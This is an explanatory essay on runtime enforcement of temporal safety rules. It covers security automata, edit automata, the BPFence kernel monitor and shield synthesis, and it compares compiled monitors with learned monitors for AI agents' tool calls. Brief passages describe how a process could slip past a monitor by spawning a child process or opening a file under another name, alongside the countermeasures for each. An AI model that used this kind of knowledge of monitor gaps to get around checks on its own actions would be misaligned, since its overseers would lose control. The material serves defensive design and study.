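# Enforcing temporal safety rules at runtime with learned monitors

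## Temporal rules, monitors and enforcement

A temporal safety rule forbids certain sequences of events in a running system. For example, a program may be allowed to read confidential files and to send messages, but not to send a message after reading a confidential file. Operating systems need such rules, and so do AI agents that call tools such as a file reader or a mail client. In runtime enforcement, a mechanism runs alongside the system, tracks its actions one at a time, and stops any action that would break the rule.

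Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule in a formal language, and a tool translates it into a program that enforces it. A more recent alternative is to train a model on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and act on its verdicts. Comparing the two requires some terms, most of which come from program verification.

### Events, traces and bad prefixes

The *target* is the system being monitored. An *event* is one observable step of the target, and a *trace* is the sequence of events from one run. The size of a step can vary. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which much of the later work builds on, allows anything from single memory accesses to method calls. For an AI agent, the natural event is a tool call. The choice of event affects what a rule covers, since a rule about sends applies only to actions that appear in the trace as sends. Schneider warns that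 a target may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep inside it, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all.

A *bad prefix* is a finite beginning of a trace that no continuation can make compliant. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines it formally. Let L be the set of infinite traces that comply with the rule. A finite sequence x is a bad prefix for L if, for every infinite sequence y, x followed by y lies outside L. A run that stops fits this definition if we pad it with endless idle steps. A *safety property* is a rule for which every violating trace begins with a bad prefix.

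Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so no later event can undo the violation. Every violating trace has a shortest bad prefix, and after its last event the run can no longer satisfy the rule. An enforcer has to stop that event. Stopping an earlier one would interfere with a run that could still have satisfied the rule.

Safety properties contrast with *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as a program terminating or every request getting an answer. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined a liveness property as one for which every finite beginning has some compliant continuation. Such a property has no bad prefixes, so an observer of the running system can never declare a violation. However long a request has waited, the answer may still come. With a deadline, the rule becomes a safety property. "Every request gets an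 answer within ten steps" is violated once ten steps pass without an answer, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

Many practical rules combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, gives the example of a traffic light that, after someone presses the button, must stay red until it turns green and must eventually turn green. The monitor that Spot builds for this rule raises an alarm if the light changes from red to anything other than green. A light that stays red forever triggers no alarm, because that violates the liveness part of the rule.

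### Judging, monitoring and enforcing

Someone judging a finished trace has the whole record and can take as long as necessary. They can use later events to interpret earlier ones and see whether an awaited answer ever arrived.

A *monitor* in the running case reads events as they occur and gives a verdict on the rule from only the trace so far. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a version of temporal logic suited to this task. Its verdict on a finite beginning of a trace is "true" if every continuation complies with the rule, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. For the rule against sending after reading, the verdict is "unknown" until the first violation and "false" from then on. It is never "true", because a target that has complied so far can always read a file and then send.

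An *enforcer* is a monitor that can also halt, block, delay or replace the target's actions, so it needs its verdict before the action takes effect. In 2002, Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* described a tool for testing software at NASA. The program under test emits events to an observer that runs in parallel and prints a warning when the rule fails. This helps find bugs, but the warning appears after the action has taken effect. In Schneider's design, the target must submit each step to the enforcer before taking it. If the rule permits the step, the target proceeds. Otherwise, the enforcer terminates the target. Both designs can use the same logical test, but an enforcer must also stand between the target and the outside world, have enough control to stop the target, and respond quickly enough for the target to remain usable.

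What counts as doing this job well? Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat an enforcer as a device that takes in the sequence of actions the target wants to perform and puts out the sequence that actually happens. They ask two things of it:

- *Soundness*: whatever the target attempts, the output complies with the rule.
- *Transparency*: if the attempted sequence already complies, the output is equivalent to it.

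Equivalent runs need not be identical. On many systems closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once, so an enforcer can drop the second close and the run is still equivalent. Ligatti and colleagues also define a stricter form of enforcement, in which the enforcer must pass each action of a compliant run before it considers the next one. Interactive programs usually need the strict form, because an action has to return a value before the program can continue. The same is true of a tool-using agent that reads the result of one call before it chooses the next, so an enforcer cannot hold back the agent's calls until the end of the run.

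Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an enforcer that outputs nothing is sound for any rule that an idle system would satisfy, but such an enforcer is useless. Errors in soundness and transparency therefore need separate counts. Soundness fails when the monitor allows a forbidden action (a *missed violation*), and transparency fails when it stops a permitted one (a *false block*).

### Three example rules

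*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for rules about the order of events. It adds to the ordinary connectives ("and", "not", and "if … then", written →) a few operators that refer to other moments in the trace. Three of them are enough here:

- G φ ("always φ") holds if φ is true at every point of the trace.
- once φ holds if φ is true now or was true at some earlier point.
- φ since ψ holds if ψ is true now or was true at some earlier point, and φ has been true at every point after that one.

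The last two refer only to the past, which suits an enforcer because it can't observe the future. This restriction loses little because, as Kupferman and Vardi note, a safety formula is standardly defined as G φ, where φ is a statement about the present and past, and this definition is equivalent to the one based on bad prefixes.

The *read-send rule* is the one from the opening paragraph. No send may follow a read:

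G(send → not once read)

The *approval rule* permits a send only if the latest decision was to approve, not to revoke. A supervisor may change their mind any number of times, and only the most recent decision counts:

G(send → (not revoke since approve))

The *switch rule* permits a send only after an even number of toggles. For example, a button might turn a maintenance mode on and off, with sending forbidden while the mode is on. No LTL formula expresses this rule. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that LTL cannot express certain properties, such as whether a count is even or odd, that are easy to write as regular expressions, the usual notation for patterns in strings.

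All three rules nevertheless have very small state machines. Schneider's *security automaton* is a state machine that permits an event only if it has a transition for that event from its current state. His first illustration of the idea is the read-send rule, with one state for "no file read" and another for "file read". The other two rules work the same way:

| Rule | Starting state | Other state | What changes the state | Where send has no transition |
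|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-send | no file read | file read | a read, in one direction only | file read |
| Approval | not approved | approved | approve and revoke | not approved |
| Switch | even | odd | every toggle | odd |

Events not in the table leave the state unchanged. Each machine has two states, so one bit of memory is enough to run it, however long the trace grows. The bit is necessary because a machine with only one state would have to treat every send alike.

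For the two rules with formulas, one can derive the bit from the formula. Havelund and Roşu use the fact that the truth of a backward-looking formula depends only on the current event and on the formula's truth one event ago. "Once read" is true now if the current event is a read, or if it was already true. "Not revoke since approve" is true now if the current event is an approval, or if it was already true and the current event is not a revocation. Their method turns any such formula into a short program that stores two bits for each subformula. The part of the read-send rule inside the "always" has five subformulas, so the program stores ten bits, but only the value of "once read" has to be kept from one event to the next.

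The rules differ in what the bit records. In the read-send machine, the bit changes at most once. In the approval machine, it depends only on the latest approval or revocation. In the switch machine, no event overrides the earlier ones, so the bit depends on every toggle since the start of the run.

Suppose a target tries to send a message, read a file, write a note to its own disk and send another message, in that order. The read-send machine handles these actions as follows.

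| Attempted event | State before | Transition | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| send | no file read | yes | no file read |
| read | no file read | yes | file read |
| write | file read | yes | file read |
| send | file read | none | the enforcer stops the send |

The two sends may be identical, but the rule allows only the first, so no filter that inspects each action in isolation can enforce it. After three events the verdict is still "unknown", because a run that never sends again would comply. The fourth event would complete the shortest bad prefix. If the enforcer halts the target here, it leaves the compliant trace send, read, write. If it only blocks the action and lets the target continue, the machine stays in the "file read" state and every later send will be blocked too. Allowing the second send because the enforcer no longer has a record of the read would be a missed violation,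 and stopping the first send would be a false block.

### Compiled and fitted enforcers

A *reference monitor* is an enforcer that sees every relevant action, that the target cannot bypass or alter, and that is small enough for people to check. Schneider showed that enforcers that work only by watching a target's steps and halting it can enforce only safety properties. A *shield* is an enforcer that an algorithm computes from a specification and a model of the target's surroundings. The algorithm solves a game against those surroundings so that a safe action always remains available. A *learned monitor* takes its verdicts from a model fitted to data, typically a *sequence model*, which is a neural network, such as a recurrent network or a transformer, that reads a sequence item by item.

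For the three example rules, the compiled version is a program with one bit of state. A reader can check it in a minute, and it gives the right answer on every trace of any length, as long as the events reach it correctly. A sequence model trained on labelled traces may well agree with that program on every trace in its test set, but whether it agrees on other traces has to be established empirically. Its record of the read, the revocation or the toggle is also somewhere in a large array of numbers instead of in a named variable. However, the model may work where nobody has managed to write the rule down, or where the events arrive as free text. The question is how much soundness, transparency and ability to check either an enforcer loses when a learned model replaces the compiled rule.

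## Reference monitors and what they can enforce

### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Physical barriers and protected communication lines kept outsiders away from a machine, but did not protect it from a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's plan for defending against such a user, with the reference monitor as its central component.

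In Anderson's model, *subjects* such as users and programs try to use *objects* such as files, devices and other programs. The monitor looks up each attempt in a table of permitted accesses, for example whether this user may read this file. Anderson requires three things of the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
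- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they cannot know that it works correctly in every case.

Trying to break into the system is no substitute for the third requirement. Anderson reports that every known "tiger team", a group assigned to find a way in, had succeeded. If one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown, because the team might have missed a flaw.

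Anderson's example of a system that fell short is GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data, however, the program had to call the operating system, which carried out the request mostly with the confinement switched off. The operating system itself was too large to qualify as a reference monitor, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

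A learned monitor can largely meet the first two requirements, because they depend on where the monitor sits and who can write to it. The third is much harder to meet, because nobody can yet analyse a large neural network completely. Passing all its tests therefore doesn't show that a learned monitor is free of flaws, just as a tiger team's failure to break a system doesn't show that the system is secure.

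Anderson's table also doesn't record what a user has already done. It only lists who may read which file. Rules about the order of events need a monitor that keeps state, and Schneider worked out what such a monitor can and cannot enforce.

### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider shows in three steps why monitors that only watch a target and halt it can enforce only safety properties.

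First, the monitor observes only one run. In Schneider's most general definition, a security policy is a condition on the whole set of runs that a target could produce, and some policies cannot be checked one run at a time. For instance, whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the message would have contained in other runs, where the secret was different. A monitor of this kind can exactly enforce only policies that can be checked on each run separately.

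Second, the monitor's decisions can depend only on the run so far. Suppose a customer has taken some goods and not yet paid. The run would comply if the customer then paid, but the target might stop before that, and the finished run would violate the rule. The monitor therefore has to prevent the customer from taking goods before paying, which also prevents the runs in which the customer would have paid afterward. In general, if the monitor must reject a finite trace, it must also reject every continuation of that trace.

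Third, the monitor has to reject a violating run after finitely many steps, because a verdict that never arrives stops nothing.

Taken together, these conditions mean that every violating run begins with a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

The argument depends on what the monitor can see and do, not on how it computes its verdict, so the same limit applies to a learned monitor that watches and halts. Schneider excludes from this limit mechanisms that have more information, such as a compiler that analyses the target's code before it runs. A model trained on thousands of earlier runs also has some extra information, since it may have learned that customers nearly always pay. But soundness also has to cover the rare run in which a customer doesn't pay.

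A monitor can therefore enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one. If every run that satisfies rule A also satisfies rule B, a monitor that enforces A lets through no violation of B. Schneider notes that mechanisms that claim to prevent information leaks work this way. The read-send rule, for example, is probably meant to keep confidential content out of messages. It does this by forbidding all messages after a read, so it also stops a message that says only "running ten minutes late". Stopping that message is correct under the rule as written, but it is a false block given what the rule's author wanted.

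A related consequence is that several halting monitors in series enforce all of their rules at once.

### The automaton beside the target

Schneider's security automaton puts the theorem into practice. The enforcer runs a fresh copy of the automaton alongside each target and terminates the target at the first step for which the automaton has no transition.

The state can be more than a single bit or a node in a diagram. In one of Schneider's examples, it is an access table like Anderson's, and the transitions include operations that grant and remove rights, so the table depends on the history of the run instead of being fixed.

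Checking every step can be slow, particularly if the steps are machine instructions. Schneider points out that the enforcer can skip any event that would leave the state unchanged. Under the read-send rule, only reads matter before the first read, and only sends matter after it. However, a filter has to decide which events to forward, and a target that corrupts the filter can hide a read from the automaton. Another way to save time is to insert the automaton's code into the target's program. Schneider describes prototypes that did this for Intel machine code and for Java. This approach requires trusting the tool that rewrites the program.

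Not every safety property is enforceable in this way. Schneider's design assumes three things about the enforcer.

**Bounded memory.** A computer has finite memory, so it can't fully implement a security automaton with infinitely many states. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must equal the sum of all its earlier values at each step, which would require the enforcer to store a total that can grow without limit. He doubts that this matters much in practice, since the policies that real systems enforce need only modest storage. Limited memory is a much more serious problem for an enforcer that keeps only the most recent events, or only a list of which events have occurred.

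**Control over the target.** The enforcer must be able to stop the target from producing further events. Schneider shows that this can be impossible even for a safety property. His example, Real-Time Availability, is a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The deadline makes it a safety property, but the passage of time completes the violation, and terminating the target does not stop time. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the enforcer can prevent a violation by halting the target, because a halted target takes no more steps, although the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

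Instead of terminating the target, the enforcer can refuse the step and notify the target, which can then try something else. According to Schneider, allowing this alternative does not enlarge the class of enforceable rules. Refusal is often the more natural response for an AI agent, since the agent can read an error message and choose another tool call. Some systems, such as a vehicle in motion, cannot safely stop at all, so their enforcer must always have a safe action to offer.

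**Integrity of the mechanism** requires the input to be correct and complete, so that every relevant step of the target reaches the automaton as the right event. It also requires that the target cannot change the automaton's state or transitions, and that state changes follow the transition function.

The first two parts restate Anderson's requirements that the mechanism always runs and that nobody can tamper with it. The last part distinguishes compiled monitors from learned ones, since only a compiled monitor follows the automaton by construction.

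### Enforcers that edit the run

Schneider gives an example from electronic commerce: after a customer pays, the provider must not do anything except serve that customer. This rule is a safety property, and a two-state automaton can enforce it. But it still allows the provider to take the money and stop. The stronger rule that every payment leads to service is not a safety property, and a monitor cannot enforce it by halting a provider that has already stopped.

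An enforcer with more powers can handle some rules of this stronger kind. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker describe monitors that can terminate the target, suppress individual actions and insert new ones. Ligatti and colleagues call a monitor with all these powers an *edit automaton*. It can delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later, once the run makes it acceptable.

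One example is a market in which customers take apples and pay for them. In a simple version, a customer who takes apples must eventually pay for them, and must do so before taking more. An automaton can enforce this policy.

| Attempted action | Actions that take effect | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| browse | browse | nothing |
| take 3 apples | none | take 3 |
| pay for 3 | take 3, pay for 3 | nothing |
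| take 2 apples | none | take 2 |
| the customer leaves | none | take 2, permanently |

The output is "browse, take 3, pay for 3", which complies. A monitor that can only halt has no good option when the customer first reaches for the apples. If it allows the taking, the customer may leave without paying. Requiring payment in advance would be a stricter rule that stops customers who take first and then pay.

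Transparency determines what the automaton may do while it waits. Suppose the customer browses between taking and paying. The automaton can hold back the browsing too and release everything in the original order, or it can let the browsing through at once. The second option is transparent only if the chosen equivalence ignores the order of browsing and taking. Either way, the automaton must release all the held actions once the customer has paid.

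On a run that never ends, this works only if the automaton can release its held actions again and again. The same three authors later described the rules that allow this and called them *renewal properties*. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. The automaton can release everything it holds at the end of each compliant beginning, so no action waits forever on a compliant run.

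Every safety property is a renewal property. If a trace complies with a safety rule, all its beginnings comply, and if it violates the rule, none of its beginnings comply from some point on. The market rule is also a renewal property, although it is not a safety property. It would no longer be a renewal property if customers could take a second lot before paying for the first. A customer could then pay for every lot eventually but always owe for the latest one. This run complies with the rule, but after the first taking the accounts are never all settled. An automaton that has to preserve the order of actions would therefore hold back the first taking and every later action forever.

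While an action is held, the target must run without its result. Strict enforcement forbids this delay on a compliant run, so the automaton loses its advantage over a monitor that can only halt the target. It would have to let the customer take the apples at once, since payment might follow, and if the customer then left without paying, the output would violate the rule. Strict enforcement is therefore limited to safety properties, unless the enforcer has advance information that the target will always pay.

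Whether an enforcer can hold back a tool-using agent's action depends on the action. It cannot hold back a read, because the agent needs the contents to continue, but it can hold back a send, which usually returns little more than a confirmation. If an agent tries to send a message before a supervisor has approved it, an edit automaton for the approval rule could keep the message and release it when the approval arrives. Because the attempted sequence broke the rule, the transparency requirement does not apply, and the output only has to comply with the rule.

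### Events that the enforcer can only observe

Halting and editing both work only if the enforcer can intervene in time, and the clock in Schneider's availability example shows that it sometimes can't. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, credit Basin and colleagues (2013) with building this limit into the theory. Basin and colleagues distinguish *controllable* events, which the enforcer can prevent, from events it can only observe.

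Under this distinction, not every safety property is enforceable. A rule is enforceable only if no event outside the enforcer's control can complete a bad prefix. If such an event could turn a compliant trace into a violating one, the enforcer would be unable to prevent the violation.

The three example rules pass this test if the enforcer controls sends. A read alone never violates the read-send rule, a revocation alone never violates the approval rule, and a toggle alone never violates the switch rule. The supervisor may revoke an approval at any time, and the enforcer only has to detect the revocation before the next send.

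If the enforcer could observe sends but not prevent them, it could not enforce the read-send rule as written. It could still ensure compliance by preventing every read, but that stricter rule would also stop a target that would have read a file and never sent anything.

Khoury and Hallé generalise the two classes to a lattice of levels of control, which covers intermediate cases such as an action that the enforcer can block but cannot perform on the target's behalf.

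### A compiled monitor inside the Linux kernel

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) applies these ideas to Linux, where programs have to go through the kernel to open files, connect to the network or start other programs. eBPF lets small additional programs run inside the kernel at fixed points called *hooks*. Galletta's system, BPFence, compiles temporal rules into eBPF programs.

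One of Galletta's examples concerns an attacker who has broken into a server and wants to move on to another machine. The attacker reads a private key for SSH (a protocol for remote login), connects to the other machine on port 22, and executes a command. Each step is ordinary, and many legitimate programs do one of them. The rule forbids the whole sequence:

G(not (execute and once (connect to port 22 and once read key)))

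BPFence stores one flag for each "once" in the rule. It sets the first flag when a process reads a key, and the second when the process connects to port 22 with the first flag already set. If the process then tries to execute a program, the kernel kills the process. Two bits per process are enough for the rule, however long the process runs.

The compiler produces a small program for each hook that the rule needs, here one each for reading, connecting and executing. The programs share a table of flags. When an event reaches a hook, the program there sets any flags that the event triggers, checks whether the rule forbids the event, and either allows it or intervenes. The programs contain no loops, and the kernel checks before loading them that they will terminate and will not access memory improperly.

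Once set, a flag stays set until the process exits. This suits the read-send rule and another of Galletta's cases, a similar rule that a process that has read a sensitive file may not open a network connection. The approval and switch rules need a bit that can change back. The core of the BPFence language cannot express them because it has "once" but not "since". Their automata are just as small, but Galletta designed the language for simplicity and speed inside the kernel.

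Before a rule takes effect, BPFence also checks whether the kernel can enforce it. Some hooks run before an operation and can deny it, while others run afterwards and can only report it. A rule may deny an action or kill a process only if all the events it depends on have hooks that run beforehand. This is more cautious than necessary, since by the test in the previous section, controlling the final, forbidden event would be enough. Rules with deadlines can only raise an alert, for the same reason that Schneider's enforcer could not guarantee availability.

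Galletta proves two theorems about the automaton that BPFence derives from a rule. The first is that every violation the automaton reports has occurred, and the second is that it reports every violation that occurs. Galletta calls the first result soundness, but it is closer to what Ligatti and colleagues call transparency. Their notion of soundness is closer to the second result. The second theorem holds only if every relevant event reaches the monitor and, for deadline rules, some event arrives after the deadline.

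These proofs cover only the automaton. The translation into eBPF programs relies on a compiler of about 7,000 lines, which Galletta counts among the trusted components, along with the loader, the hardware and the entire Linux kernel. The kernel is far larger than the system that Anderson rejected as too big to check. Galletta's guarantees also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the rules, but Anderson was concerned entirely with users who do.

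A process could evade the monitor by reading the key and then starting a second process, with no flags set, to make the connection. It could also reach the key file under another name. BPFence counters the first trick by copying a process's flags to its children, and the second by identifying files by more than their path. Galletta describes these countermeasures as first steps. In both tricks, the automaton would work correctly but miss the violation because the events reaching it were incomplete or mislabeled.

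To measure the overhead of monitoring, Galletta ran a test program that opened and closed a file 100,000 times on a laptop. Without a monitor, each open/close operation took 1,318 nanoseconds.

| Rule checked at each file opening | Added time (ns) | Relative to the operation |
|---|---|---|
| one clause, no file path needed | 71 | 5.4% |
| one clause, with file path | 240 | 18.2% |
| twenty clauses, with file path | 295 | 22.4% |
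| ten history flags, with file path | 432 | 32.8% |

Most of the delay from a simple rule comes from finding out which file the process is opening. Each additional history flag adds only about 19 nanoseconds. In a more realistic test, a web server handled 5.5% fewer requests per second with two sets of rules loaded, one of them for the SSH attack. A call to a large language model takes milliseconds at best, so a learned monitor of that size could not check every file operation. The delay may be acceptable for an agent's tool calls, which are much rarer and slower.

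Galletta also tested BPFence on seven attack patterns, each with one program that imitated the attack and one that did something similar but legitimate. BPFence blocked or reported all seven attacks and left all seven legitimate programs alone. This confirms that the rules work as intended on those cases, but one legitimate program per rule gives little idea of how often the rules would interfere with ordinary work.

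## Shields computed from a specification

### Systems that cannot stop

Galletta's monitor can kill a process because a killed process does nothing further, but a car keeps moving when its controller stops. The same problem affects any *reactive system*, a system that must produce an output at every time step, such as a cruise control or a traffic light controller.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem et al., 2015) explains why earlier enforcers do not suit reactive systems. An enforcer for a reactive system cannot halt the target or hold back its actions, because it cannot add or remove time steps. It has to correct a wrong output in the same step, without knowing what comes next.

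Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that traditional enforcers intervene only when the trace is about to break the rule, which can be too late for a physical system. By then, there may be no output left that satisfies the rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, while nothing abnormal has happened yet.

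The enforcer must therefore identify in advance the states from which a violation can still be avoided. These can be computed with *reactive synthesis*, a family of algorithms that take a formal specification and compute a system that satisfies it whatever inputs arrive. Synthesising a whole controller requires specifying everything it should do, which can be as hard as writing the controller itself. A shield's specification needs only the few safety-critical rules, and the target handles the rest.

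### The safety game

For example, a vehicle might move along a track with positions 0 to 4 at speeds 0 to 2. At each step, its controller lowers the speed by one, holds it or raises it by one, within those limits. The vehicle then moves forward by its new speed. The rule is that its position must never exceed 4.

The algorithm that Alshiekh and colleagues use computes a shield as follows.

1. Translate the rule into an automaton with an error state for violations.
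2. Describe the surroundings with a second automaton. For the vehicle, this is the list of 15 combinations of position and speed, with the effect of each action.
3. Combine the two automata into a *product*, in which each state records both where the rule stands and where the surroundings stand.
4. Treat the product as a game. At each step the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the system answers with an action. The system wins if the play never reaches an error state. This is a *safety game*.
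5. Find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can always win. Start with all states except the error states. Remove every state in which some move of the environment leaves the system without an action that leads to a remaining state. Repeat until nothing changes.
6. In each remaining state, permit exactly the actions that lead to another remaining state.

Step 5 has a compact definition. Let δ(g, m, a) be the state that follows state g after the environment's move m and the system's action a, and let W₀ be the set of states that are not error states. Then

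Wᵢ₊₁ = {g in Wᵢ : for every m there is an a with δ(g, m, a) in Wᵢ}

The sets can only shrink, so the process ends if there are finitely many states. The environment can force an error from any removed state, but a system in one of the remaining states always has an action that keeps it among them.

The vehicle's environment has no choices yet, so only the controller's actions matter. The first round removes one state, position 4 at speed 2. It violates nothing, but even if the vehicle brakes, it moves one position at speed 1 and ends up at 5. The second round removes nothing. Two states can lead to the lost one, position 2 at speed 1 and position 2 at speed 2, but both also have safe actions. The winning region therefore contains 14 of the 15 states. The shield restricts the controller in six of them:

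| Position, speed | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | to 2, 0 | to 3, 1 | **forbidden** (to 4, 2) |
| 2, 2 | to 3, 1 | **forbidden** (to 4, 2) | not possible |
| 3, 1 | to 3, 0 | to 4, 1 | forbidden (position 5) |
| 3, 2 | to 4, 1 | forbidden (position 5) | not possible |
| 4, 0 | not possible | to 4, 0 | forbidden (position 5) |
| 4, 1 | to 4, 0 | forbidden (position 5) | forbidden (position 6) |

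A check that looks one step ahead would allow the two actions in bold, because position 4 is within the limit. A vehicle that starts at position 0 with speed 2 and holds its speed would pass this check twice, reach position 4 at speed 2, and then leave the track whatever it did next. Looking two steps ahead would be enough here, but not for faster vehicles. With a top speed of 10, the vehicle may need 45 more positions to stop, and breaking the rule can become unavoidable nine steps before it happens. Solving the game determines the necessary lookahead automatically. A learned monitor has the same problem as the one-step check if its training labels mark only the step that breaks the rule.

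For the read-send, approval and switch rules, the game removes nothing because the target can always do something other than send. The shield therefore forbids exactly the sends that the security automaton forbids. It can forbid more if the target also has obligations. For example, if an agent under the read-send rule must also send a report within its first ten steps, reading a file before sending the report would make it impossible to satisfy both rules. A shield would therefore forbid reading until the agent has sent the report.

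Suppose the environment can also make a move, and in any step a tailwind may push the moving vehicle one extra position. Position 3 at speed 2 is then lost too, because even if the vehicle brakes, it moves to position 4 and a gust could push it to 5. The shield must also forbid any action that leads to this state, such as holding speed at position 1 with speed 2. It forbids the action even though often no gust would come and the action would be harmless, because the game assumes the environment's worst move at every step.

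In a larger example, Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield for a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Opening the valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The product has 602 states. The shield enforces two thresholds that are not written in the specification. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

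### Filtering choices and correcting outputs

A shield can act before or after the target chooses an action, using the same winning region in either case. A *pre-shield* gives the target a list of the safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the target choose freely, then passes the action on unchanged if it is safe and replaces it if it is unsafe.

A pre-shield lets the target choose among all safe actions, but the target must be able to take a list of them as input. A post-shield also works with a finished controller that was not designed to use one. Its weakness is in choosing a replacement for an unsafe action, because several safe actions may be available and the specification does not rank them. Alshiekh and colleagues let the target submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The shield uses an action of its own only if every action on the list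 is unsafe.

They also prove *minimal interference*: the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action might lead to a violation that nothing could prevent afterwards. This differs from transparency as Ligatti and colleagues define it, because the shield alters some compliant traces. In the windy version of the example, it stops runs that would have complied if the wind had stayed calm. It must do so to guarantee safety, because it cannot wait to see whether the gust comes.

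### Returning control to the target

After the shield corrects an output, it may be unclear how to judge the target's next one. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other.

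Suppose the farm road's light is green and a faulty controller turns both lights green. The shield can either keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. The highway may turn green next if a correct controller would have shown red on both, but it has to wait if a correct controller would have kept the farm road green. Bloem and colleagues' shield keeps track of both possibilities and discards whichever one the controller's later outputs rule out. It counts a second error only when an output fits none of the remaining possibilities.

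They introduce *k-stabilisation* to limit how long a shield overrides the target. After a violation, a k-stabilising shield may change the target's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the violation. If the target errs again during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode that still enforces the rules but no longer limits its changes. Their tool starts with k = 1 and raises k until the game has a solution.

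One test ran a shield with k = 1 on a traffic light controller with two planted bugs. The first bug occasionally made the controller switch green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red on both roads for one step and then let the highway turn green. Keeping the farm road green would also have complied with the specification, but the shield would then have had to intervene again in the next step. The second bug left the farm road green when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield turned it red. As a circuit, this shield needs only five one-bit memory cells and 41 logic gates.

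A second test shows that a correction can have side effects. The test used an arbiter, a circuit that controls access to a shared data bus, with a bug that made it start a new transfer one step too early. The shield blocked the start without signaling this to the arbiter, which behaved as if the transfer were under way and started no other transfer until that one would have ended. The output complied with the rule, but the transfer never took place. An enforcer that silently replaced an AI agent's tool calls could cause the same kind of mismatch, which is a reason to report refusals to the agent.

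For some rules, no value of k is large enough. Suppose a target must choose one of two signals at the start and output it forever, which is easy to do. If a faulty target starts with neither signal, the shield has to pick one. The target may then output the other forever, so the shield would have to override every later step because of a single error.

### Shielding reinforcement learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, so without protection it finds out that an action is dangerous by trying it. Alshiekh and colleagues place a shield between the agent and its environment from the first training step, so the agent can explore only safe behaviour.

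With a post-shield, the environment may receive a different action from the one the agent proposed, so the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the result. The designer can penalise the unsafe proposal or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Crediting it gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, and its final policy may contain many of them. A penalty does not reliably remove them either, so the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

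Alshiekh and colleagues tried this on five tasks.

| Task | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | no crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | only unshielded agents received negative rewards |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 s | only a shielded agent found the best path |
| Car circling a block | no contact with walls | 2 s | the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training, the shielded one never did |
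| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | not given | similar scores, no violations with the shield |
| Water tank | as described above | under 1 s | both kinds of agent learned the best policy, shielded ones sooner |

Shielding usually did not reduce performance, and shielded agents often learned faster. One reason is that when the shield rejects a proposed action, the agent can learn about several actions at once. The successful agent on the larger grid submitted three ranked actions at a time and received no penalty for unsafe ones.

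These tasks are small, and the models of the grids were exact. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. Outside a simulator, some other component would have to extract these facts from the images, and the shield's guarantee would depend on that component.

### What the guarantee rests on

The proof that a shield works holds only if the model of the surroundings covers everything that can happen, though the model can be coarse and need not give probabilities. If the shield for the vehicle was computed from a model without wind, it permits accelerating from position 1 at speed 1 to position 3 at speed 2. A gust can then push the vehicle off the track even if it brakes.

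If the surroundings depart from the model, the shield permits every action from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues count every state after such a departure as a win for the system, since the shield only has to work where the model is correct. The shield's designers could make it raise an alarm at that point, but it offers no further protection.

Bloem and colleagues' traffic light shield needs no model of the environment, because its rules concern only an input signal and the lights the shield controls. Rules about a vehicle's position or a tank's water level need such a model, but much of it can come from physics. For an AI agent that uses the web and deals with people, it is hard to see where a complete finite model would come from. All these shields also rely on correct observations of the current state, received without delay.

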